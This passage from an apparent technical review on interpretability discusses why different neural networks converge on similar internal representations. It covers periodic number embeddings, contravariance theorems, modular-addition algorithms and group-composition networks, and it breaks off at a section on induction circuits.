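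The pattern appears in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so there are $N=1{,}000$ number embeddings. Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$. Fu and colleagues treated the list of embeddings as a signal and used a Fourier transform to break it into waves:

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

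A wave of frequency $\nu$ repeats every $T=1/\nu$ numbers, and its power is $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$. A spike at period $T$ means that the frequency $1/T$ has much more power than neighbouring frequencies. For example, if odd and even numbers have systematically different embeddings, there will be a spike at period 2.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The models included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, which are older methods that learn a vector for each word from the words around it.

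These spikes suggest that models group numbers by their last digit. To test this directly, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from $e(n)$ the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

A probe that identifies the last digit 55% of the time has a $\kappa$ of 0.5, reported as 50. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100.

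### Why a spike is not enough

Suppose we sort the numbers into classes by remainder, so that for $T=10$ one class contains 7, 17, 27 and so on. Let $C_r$ be the class with remainder $r$, $\mu_r$ its mean embedding and $\mu$ the mean of all the embeddings. Two matrices describe how the embeddings are spread out:

$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top$$

$$S_W=\frac1N\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top$$

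$S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are, and $S_W$ measures how widely the members of each class scatter around their own mean. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, which are the shorter periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on. Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{Tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. It depends only on $\Phi_T$ because averaging over a class cancels every wave that doesn't repeat every $T$ numbers.

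If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class means coincide. Logistic regression, the linear probe Fu and colleagues used, then cannot distinguish the classes. They state in their theorem that no linear probe can beat chance in this case, which is slightly too strong. Suppose 0 and 2 have the embeddings −1 and 1, while 1 and 3 both have the embedding 0. The means of the even and odd numbers coincide, but the rule "even if the embedding is above 0.5, otherwise odd" classifies three of the four numbers correctly.

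Power at period $T$ is therefore necessary for the usual probe to work, but it is not sufficient, because the scatter within each class can swamp the distance between classes. Fu and colleagues show this with an example in which each embedding is a single value. They write $n=r+mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ is the number of complete blocks of $T$ before $n$, and set

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

For $T=10$, the number 47 has $r=7$ and $m=4$. With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, 47 gets the value 35.12. The values for numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and the values for those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate the last digits perfectly.

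If $B=50$, then 47 gets 235, 48 gets 240 and 57 gets 285. The values are now in counting order, so the ten last digits repeat in turn along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Yet changing $B$ moves every class mean by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same and $\Phi_{10}$ is identical in both cases.

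Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the direction of the scatter matters too. Fu and colleagues measure separability as the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, and show that

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\lambda_{\max}}\;\le\;\text{separability}\;\le\;\frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the within-class variances along the directions of most and least scatter. In the LSTM they trained, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 8,569 times $\lambda_{\min}$. At period 10, the upper limit was therefore about 77,000 times the lower one, so the size of the spike said almost nothing about whether a probe would work. The LSTM in fact had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its separability was about 100 times lower.

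### Changing the architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They compared two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The table gives $\kappa$ for the last digit.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
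| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not reported | near 0 |

All the models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Switching optimizers changed $\kappa$ by 3 to 13 points, and neither optimizer was better for every architecture. The LSTM stayed near chance at every period, and reducing it to four layers made no difference. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with AdamW, so the fair comparison is with the Transformer's AdamW score of 72.1, but the gap is still very large.

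Fu and colleagues then added residual connections to the LSTM, which add each layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. The LSTM's $\kappa$ rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for odd versus even. The other three architectures have residual connections as standard, so at least part of the original gap came from how the LSTM's layers were connected, rather than from its nonlinear recurrence.

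Other differences could explain the rest. The LSTM had 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million for the other models, and it had no normalisation layers. It may also have been worse at modelling text. "Architecture" covers many design choices, and researchers have to change them one at a time to find which matter.

The representation also depends on model size. Probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 and 9 scored near chance on the 300-million-parameter Transformer, but 98.8, 84.4 and 92.0 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. For division by 2, 5 and 10, all eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed scored above 98, including the smallest, which has 124 million parameters. Someone who tested only small models could wrongly conclude that language models never separate numbers by their remainder after division by 7.

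### Changing the data

To find out what the model learns last digits from, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer architecture and the Muon optimizer the same and removed one kind of information at a time. They limited which tokens could attend to each other in some runs and replaced the numbers in the text in others.

| Change | What remains | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85.4 |
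| At most 8 numbers visible together | Text and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | Text and one other number | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | Text around that number | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | Medium-range patterns | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | Short-range patterns | 51.7 |
| Context of 2 tokens | Pairs of neighbouring tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | The order of numbers, but not their link to the text | 28.8 |
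| Each number resampled at random | How common each number is | near 0 |

The spikes looked nearly the same in every run, even the last, in which Fu and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The number 50, for example, was as common as before, but where it appeared no longer depended on the context.

The separable classes depend on at least two kinds of information. A model trained with only one number in context at a time still reached 45.0, so the surrounding words help. A model trained on swapped numbers reached 28.8, so the sequence of numbers helps too. The effects are hard to add up because hiding the other numbers also hid any text beyond them, so some of the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 may come from the shorter context.

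Fu and colleagues also tested whether the better embeddings were useful by fine-tuning the original model and the one trained on resampled numbers to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The original learned much faster. But resampling also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the separable classes may not explain the difference.

### Training on addition alone

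A model can also learn to separate last digits without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from scratch on addition problems, with two random seeds for each optimizer.

In one set of runs, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 200,700, the model has to produce 324 and 156. The second token is the remainder of $456+700=1{,}156$ after division by 1,000, and the extra thousand carries over to the first. In general, each output token is

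$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. The model therefore has to work with remainders in every position. The model also used the same matrix to read and write tokens, so the need to output the right remainder directly shaped its number embeddings. All the runs developed spikes at the same periods and near-perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10, whichever optimizer they used.

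In the other set of runs, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and the model didn't need to compute remainders. With Muon, the spikes appeared at unrelated periods. With AdamW, the model suddenly learned to solve new problems with one seed but never did with the other. Probe accuracy stayed near chance.

The two sets also differed in the amount of data. The single-token task has only about 500,000 distinct problems, and the model saw each about 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same six-digit addition task with two tokenizers. The model that read three digits at a time learned the usual spikes and classes, while the one that read most numbers as single tokens learned neither. This supports their explanation. However, the second tokenizer needs a separate token for almost every six-digit number, so the model would have seen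 each token far less often.

Fu and colleagues also changed the number base for six-digit addition.

| Base | Remainders the probes could identify |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

Changing the notation changes the periods 2, 5 and 10, so they are not built into the architecture. The result for base 16 is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of numbers with no common factor, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones. The number 16 is $2^4$, so it can't be split this way.

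This explanation may be incomplete. Networks trained to add modulo 113 still learn periodic representations, even though 113 is prime and so can't be split into smaller coprime factors either. And in base 16, whether a sum is odd or even still depends only on whether the two numbers are odd or even, so a model could use period 2. Experiments with more bases would help test the explanation. If it is right, models trained in base 12 should separate remainders after division by 3, 4 and 12, while models trained in base 9 should fail to separate remainders.

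### Which part of the pattern is convergence

Fu and colleagues call both the spikes and the separable classes convergent evolution, because very different systems develop them under shared constraints. The label fits the spikes poorly, because Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without using a model when they applied the Fourier transform to counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The spikes probably appear there because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 or 203.

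According to the plain-language walkthrough of *Convergent Evolution*, "almost any learning process that digests this distribution inherits the periodicity." A corpus can both set the problem a model has to solve and supply content for it to copy, and here copying seems sufficient to explain the spikes. They remained when the numbers were resampled, and the LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts. The spikes are better described as copied from a common source than as a solution each model found separately.

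Spikes can also develop without being copied from text. The models trained on nine-digit addition read no text in which round numbers were unusually common, yet they developed spikes at the same periods. In models trained on text, both causes could contribute. Researchers could separate them by training on text in which every number is equally common but still appears in suitable contexts.

The distinction also affects how much weight to give earlier findings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies, while the embeddings of random word pieces showed no such agreement. This baseline rules out a general similarity between the models' embeddings as the explanation, but the models could still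 have copied the pattern from how common each number is in their training data.

Their wave-based probes are stronger evidence. In six models, these probes recovered a number's value from activations on ordinary sentences, in most cases with over 90% accuracy. The pattern may still have exceptions, since *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that OLMo 2 32B deviates from it.

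The separable classes are more plausibly a case of convergence. Number frequencies alone do not produce them, three quite different architectures learned them, and they appeared both in models trained on text and in Transformers trained only on addition. The comparison between architectures is weaker evidence because those models all read the same text through the same tokenizer. The classes in the addition runs are closer to having an independent origin, since those runs shared only decimal notation and three-digit tokens with the text models. However, the addition runs used a single architecture and only two seeds per optimizer.

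### Circles that come from word statistics

Other shared representations may also come from simple statistics of text. Many language models arrange the months in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn from a table whose entries are approximately

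$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

An entry in the table is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues found that the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them, so the entry for January and March is about the same as the one for June and August. This makes each row of the months' table roughly the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of a table with this pattern are waves.

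Earlier work had shown that these methods build their embeddings from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A month at angle $\theta$ around the year therefore gets coordinates proportional to

$$(a_1\cos\theta,\;a_1\sin\theta,\;a_2\cos2\theta,\;a_2\sin2\theta,\;\dots)$$

The amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ shrink as the waves get faster, so the first two coordinates dominate and trace a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them. Both predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

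The theory explains why the circle appears in such different models, even if none of them needs it for a task: any method that compresses these pair statistics will tend to produce it. The circle thus falls between the copied spikes and the separable number classes. Pair statistics also partly account for the number classes, since word2vec reached a $\kappa$ of 29.3 for the last digit, compared with 85.4 for the Transformer trained on the same text.

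Karkada and colleagues also removed the most obvious cause, direct co-occurrence between months. They deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the embeddings, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

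A mechanism can therefore survive the removal of one cause if another is enough to produce it. If Karkada and colleagues had stopped after deleting the pairs of months, they might have wrongly concluded that the circle did not come from word statistics. To rule out a kind of information as the cause, researchers have to remove every source of it.

The timing of the measurement matters too. Chen, Luo and Pan (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. When Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating the same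 number of random samples had little effect.

The induction heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed the influential samples or repeated them. If they had measured only early in training, the removed samples would have looked essential. The experiment suggests that these samples affect how quickly the heads form, and that ordinary text contains enough repetition to produce the heads eventually.

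Even when we know why a representation appears, we may not know whether the model uses it. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it works out what comes six months after August by adding 6 to 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. It does the addition with general-purpose number features, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12.

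## Estimating how many solutions a task allows

Because retraining large models is expensive, it would help to know in advance how many workable solutions a task has. If there is only one, any two models that do the task well must use it. If there are thousands and two models use the same one, the similarity probably has another cause, such as shared weights or data.

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and so the more alike any two of those networks will be. They called this the contravariance principle, and wanted it to explain why networks trained on tasks such as recognising objects develop internal responses similar to those in animal brains. But they did not define "hard" or "fewer solutions" mathematically.

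### Counting solutions in a model of gene regulation

A simple biological model shows how difficulty can reduce the number of solutions. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated species that evolve a new organ by changing the activity of a fixed set of regulatory genes. Selection favours a particular value for each of several traits, so a perfectly adapted species satisfies

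$$Cx=z$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of gene $j$, $z_i$ is the best value for trait $i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the effect of the gene on the trait. There is one equation per trait and one unknown per gene.

Suppose a trait depends on two genes and requires $2x_1+x_2=4$. Infinitely many combinations work, including $(1,2)$ and $(2,0)$. If a second trait requires $x_1+x_2=3$, only $(1,2)$ is left. In general, with $n$ genes and $k$ independent traits, the solutions form a space of $n-k$ dimensions.

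Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with 50 genes and 20 lineages. When the lineages started from different levels of gene activity, they generally ended up more alike when more traits were under selection. When they all started from the same ancestor, the differences between them first grew with the number of traits and then shrank. This is because lineages with few traits under selection hardly had to change and still resembled their ancestor, while those with many had to change a lot but had few ways to do so.

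Models fine-tuned from one base might follow the same pattern. They could remain alike because the new task required almost no change, or because it allowed only one kind of change. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much each model differs from the base.

The simulations also suggest another explanation for deep homology, such as the use of Pax6 in separately evolved eyes. Simulated lineages that had inherited the same regulatory genes came to use them in the same way, even without the simple precursor of the organ that biologists often assume the common ancestor had.

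The convergence was weaker when the genes' effects on the traits could evolve too. Convergence also depends on the number of traits relative to the number of genes. With 40 traits, 50 genes leave only 10 dimensions of freedom, while 5,000 genes leave 4,960. Applying the same reasoning to a neural network requires knowing how much of its capacity the task uses.

### When similar layers must have matching units

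In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about networks. In their basic setting, each layer computes a vector $z$ of weighted sums, one per unit, and passes every entry through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

They define two ways in which layers of networks A and B can be aligned over the inputs of a task. Under weak alignment, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns A's vectors into B's:

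$$z^B=Tz^A+a$$

The map must not merge distinct vectors. Under strong alignment, each unit in A has its own partner in B, which differs from it only by a scale factor. AxisAlign is the share of A's units that have such a partner.

Suppose A has two units with values $z_1$ and $z_2$, while B's are $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. The layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. After ReLU, A's outputs bend where $z_1=0$ or $z_2=0$, but B's bend where $z_1=-z_2$ or $z_1=z_2$. An affine map can't move these bends, so if the next layer uses them, the two networks will no longer be weakly aligned at that layer. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity, the units between must bend in the same places, which makes them the same units up to scale.

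The argument covers only units that the task uses. With ReLU, a used unit has to be positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer has to give its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by $m(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units in the layer with which any network of that design can bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If network A achieves that loss with $d$ units in the layer, and the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

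$$\text{AxisAlign}\ge\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

If the task requires 384 used units and the layer has 512, at least 75% of the units must match. If it requires only 50, the guaranteed share drops to about 10%, although the actual share could be higher.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so a second theorem allows for error by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the errors at the two layers. The penalty also depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated, so researchers can't yet use the theorem to get a number for two real models.

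Two networks can have the same set of distinct units and still have a low CKA. If one network has 20 copies of a unit and the other has only one, that unit influences the distances between inputs much more in the first network.

### Working backwards from the output

The theorem on matching units assumes that the networks are already similar at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi's other main result, which they call zippering, explains how that similarity could arise from the task. It requires minimal networks, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what others do. The proof works backwards:

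1. Assume that the two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer.
2. Each network builds that layer by adding up the outputs of units in the layer before it. Two minimal sets of units can produce the same sums only if they match, apart from exceptional cases.
3. The units in the earlier layer therefore match, so that layer is aligned too.
4. Repeat the argument for the layer before that one.

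The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed in image classifiers trained from different random seeds. Linear maps between two networks worked well just before each nonlinearity, worse just after it, and well again before the next one, like the two sides of a zip.

The exceptional cases have zero probability if weights are drawn at random from all possible weights. Training doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

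The approximate version of the theorem may also be of little use for deep networks, because an error at the output can grow at each step back through the layers. If every layer could double the error, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000, and the bound depends on the square of the error. The theorem could then give no useful guarantee about the early layers of two networks, even if their outputs were very similar.

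### Whether large language models meet the conditions

The theorems compare layers of similar design, so comparing two Transformers is reasonable, even if their widths and depths differ. Yamins and Nayebi extend the results to Transformers. Matching can occur between individual hidden units in the MLP blocks and between attention heads, but not between coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. Two residual streams can be weakly aligned without sharing any coordinates. Researchers who look for matching units in the residual stream may therefore miss matches inside the blocks.

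Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to recurrent networks, but their main proofs do not compare a Transformer with a state-space model. Such a comparison would first need a way to decide which parts of the two models correspond.

The evidence for weak alignment at adjacent layers is only partial. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at similar relative depths arranged inputs in similar ways. The theorems require a stronger match, in which an affine map predicts one model's activations from the other's with little error. Models that share many nearest neighbours may still be far from meeting this requirement.

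The most doubtful condition is that the task needs most of the units. Large models have much spare capacity, and developers can often remove parts of them without much harm. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the number of required units should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of parameters. They also point out that larger models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that they use the added capacity.

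But a wider layer can improve predictions without the task needing nearly all its units. If removing half of a layer's units did not raise the loss, $m(\varepsilon)/d$ would be at most 0.5. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating the ratio by pruning layers or by retraining the model with narrower ones, but they do not report such measurements for a language model.

Even a high ratio would not guarantee that a particular circuit recurs. Identifying an indirect object is a tiny part of predicting text, so even if 75% of units had to match, the circuit for indirect objects could be among the other 25%. The theorems are also about networks that succeed, so they don't explain why language models were more alike on problems they failed, though the exception in mathematics is closer to what the principle predicts.

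### Agreement that comes from training

Separately trained networks may share a solution even when a task has many, because training tends to find the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) showed this with small recurrent networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must keep a running total of the signal the cue selects.

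They trained 40 networks on this task, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 found the solution reported in earlier studies. The networks stored the total as a position along a line of states, and activity at each point on the line barely changes without input. Someone who saw only these runs could easily conclude that the task has no other solution.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty that grew as its activity became better at predicting a standard network's activity. They excluded the part of the activity that produces the output, since two networks that give the same answers have to share that part. The new network solved the task with oscillating activity instead of storing the total along a line of nearly still states. In another task, which requires remembering three on-off values, the penalised networks stored the values without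 settling into stable states. Some of the alternative solutions did better than the standard one under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

Repeated training therefore shows how many solutions a particular training method tends to find, which may be far fewer than the task allows. This is enough to predict what another run of the same method will produce. It is weaker evidence about a model with a different architecture or optimizer, which may arrive at other solutions. Searching for alternatives with a penalty is a better test of whether the task requires the mechanism, although a failed search doesn't prove that no alternatives exist.

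Task difficulty also seems to matter. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience. As Yamins and Nayebi describe the results, harder tasks made the networks' dynamics (how their activity changes over time) more alike but their weights more different. Counting different sets of weights would therefore have suggested that harder tasks have more solutions.

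Solutions to the same task can also have only some parts in common. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal solutions for producing slow and fast rhythms. Across training runs, the units that generated the slow theta rhythm remained largely independent of the rest, but other aspects of the solution varied.

### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

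In small algebra tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm a network uses and compare solutions directly. The best-studied task is modular addition, where a network receives $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. With $n=12$, this is addition on a clock face, where $10+6$ gives 4.

Trained networks place each number on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa,\sin wa)$. Here $w=2\pi k/n$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle. In the algorithm known as the clock, the network adds the two angles using identities such as

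$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct answer. The method requires the network to multiply its inputs together.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes a second algorithm that avoids this multiplication. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 6 on a clock face lies in the direction of 8. Doubling that angle gives 16, which is 4 on the clock.

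The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, so it has no direction and the method fails. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. A network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

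Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in networks with fixed, uniform attention and the clock algorithm in networks with learned attention. The reanalysis in *On the geometry and topology of representations* covers hundreds of networks trained with $n=59$, as well as the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues released.

After attention, both types of network arranged inputs in almost the same disc shape, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation within a frequency. One would expect this arrangement from the pizza algorithm. According to the analysis, networks could in theory implement the original clock algorithm, but it doesn't arise naturally.

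A third design, in which the network received the two embeddings side by side instead of mixed together, produced a different shape. The network arranged the inputs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which took up four dimensions. *On the geometry and topology of representations* treats the disc and the torus as members of one class because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

Under Yamins and Nayebi's definition, however, the two networks aren't even weakly aligned. The torus has different points for $3+5$ and $5+3$, while the disc has a single point for both, so no map from the disc to the torus can separate them. Whether these networks count as evidence for universality therefore depends on the definition.

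### One algorithm with many versions

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single description that covers clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one solve a problem about remainders by splitting it into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

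The exact theorem can't split the problem when $n$ is prime, as 59 is. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Each first-layer neuron responds to a wave of one frequency, so it is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets, and the correct answer is the number where these sets overlap most.

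They also prove how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if the number of frequencies exceeds

$$\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a probability of 95% and a margin of 10%, six frequencies are enough when $n=59$ and nine when $n=5{,}900$. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

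Any set of networks will look the same under a vague enough description, so it matters that this description makes predictions that could have failed. McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies, while deeper networks and those with trainable embeddings learned far fewer.

The number of solutions now depends on what one counts. The table does this for networks that use five frequencies to add modulo 59.

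| Level of description | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1 |
| Abstract algorithm | 1, if McCracken and colleagues are right |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | 2 (disc or torus) |
| Choice of five frequencies out of 29 | 118,755 |
| Exact weights | Unlimited |

The task does not favor one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 59 keeps correct sums correct but rearranges the frequencies, so the random seed has to determine which ones a network uses. We could usually predict that the next network will use a handful of waves, but a prediction that it will use frequency 7 would usually be wrong. The symmetry is weaker for $n=66$, which has factors, and networks more often used frequencies that split that problem exactly.

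The zippering theorem requires networks to agree on their outputs, which is a stronger condition than agreeing on the answers. Two of these networks can answer every problem correctly while using different frequencies. Their scores for the wrong answers then follow different waves, so no affine map relates their final layers and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Two explanations of the same group networks

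Work on group composition followed a similar course. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues tested both MLPs and Transformers on seven groups and explained the networks' method as matrix multiplication. They expected networks to learn the simplest matrices, but some networks trained on reorderings of five objects learned larger matrices when smaller ones would have worked.

Later that year, Stander and colleagues offered a rival explanation for the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), arguing that it sorts reorderings into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains the 24 reorderings that put the second object in fourth place. The network can identify the answer from enough of the cosets that contain it, much as the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify the number 10.

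In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in the weights that connects the two accounts. For five objects, one family of matrices acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, one per object. Each matrix corresponds to a reordering of the objects, and multiplying by it shuffles the vectors in the same way. Tracking where the matrix sends a vector is therefore the same as tracking which coset the reordering belongs to.

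Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. If the explanation captures what the weights do, a program should be able to guarantee high accuracy without trying every input. For 45% of the networks, their program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from loose proofs rather than from networks that work differently.

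McCracken and colleagues conjecture that cosets, or approximate versions of them, will explain networks trained on any group. They tested modular addition and relied on earlier work for reorderings, so most groups remain unexamined. A shared form of solution has some theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that two-layer networks trained on every possible pair of inputs learn wave-like representations and their generalisations to other groups.

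All these tasks require an exact answer that depends on both inputs in a highly regular way. Even a small change can remove the pressure towards a shared solution. The single-token addition runs, for example, did not develop the usual number classes. Most of what a language model does is less regular than modular addition, so its solutions may vary at higher levels of description too.

### Systems with different inputs and needs

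Contravariance is about systems that solve the same task, while the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is mainly about systems whose tasks, inputs or resources differ. In biology, an animal's umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. For example, bees see ultraviolet light but not red, which suits their need to find flowers.

Bosch and colleagues argue that such differences are adaptations, and that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience still wouldn't represent the world as a human does. They make a similar point about classically trained image classifiers, which rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. If the differences were only random errors on the way to one ideal representation, they should not follow a consistent pattern.

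Their opponents can point to the striking similarity between many networks and human brains. Bosch and colleagues reply that researchers have sampled a narrow range of systems. Most of the vision models learned from people's photographs of human surroundings, and many learned categories that people had named. Most are also convolutional networks or Transformers. Bosch and colleagues suggest training models on smell or echolocation, with other objectives and architectures, to find out where the similarity ends.

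Contravariance makes a prediction different from both the Platonic and the Umwelt hypotheses.

| | Platonic Representation Hypothesis | Contravariance | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hard task and similar design | Capable models converge. | Minimal models converge, even in individual units. | Models are alike where their constraints overlap. |
| Different tasks or data | Capable models still converge. | The theorems make no prediction. | Systematic differences remain. |
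| Parts that models don't share | Errors or incomplete learning | Redundant or unused units, among other things | Often adaptations to different constraints |

Contravariance and the Umwelt hypothesis are compatible because a task is one of the constraints that systems can share. Yamins and Nayebi expect models trained on different tasks to be less similar than models that solve the same task.

The Umwelt hypothesis is harder to refute than the Platonic one because one can attribute any similarity between two models to overlapping constraints and any difference to a constraint that differed. Contravariance has the same weakness if researchers call a task hard only after finding that its solutions are similar. To test either idea, researchers need to measure the constraint before predicting how similar the models will be.

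Researchers could test the Umwelt and Platonic hypotheses directly by training several language models on computer code and several on fiction, keeping the architecture, tokenizer and amount of text the same. They could then compare the models on passages that both groups handle well. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, differences between the groups should be larger than differences between seeds within a group, and they should persist as the models get bigger, whereas if the Platonic hypothesis is right, the gap between the groups should shrink as the models get bigger.

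## Looking for the same circuit in a different architecture

The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, is the best-studied candidate for a circuit that recurs across architectures, not just across Transformers. Researchers first described it in Transformers and have since looked for it in Mamba and in diffusion language models.

### How the induction circuit works

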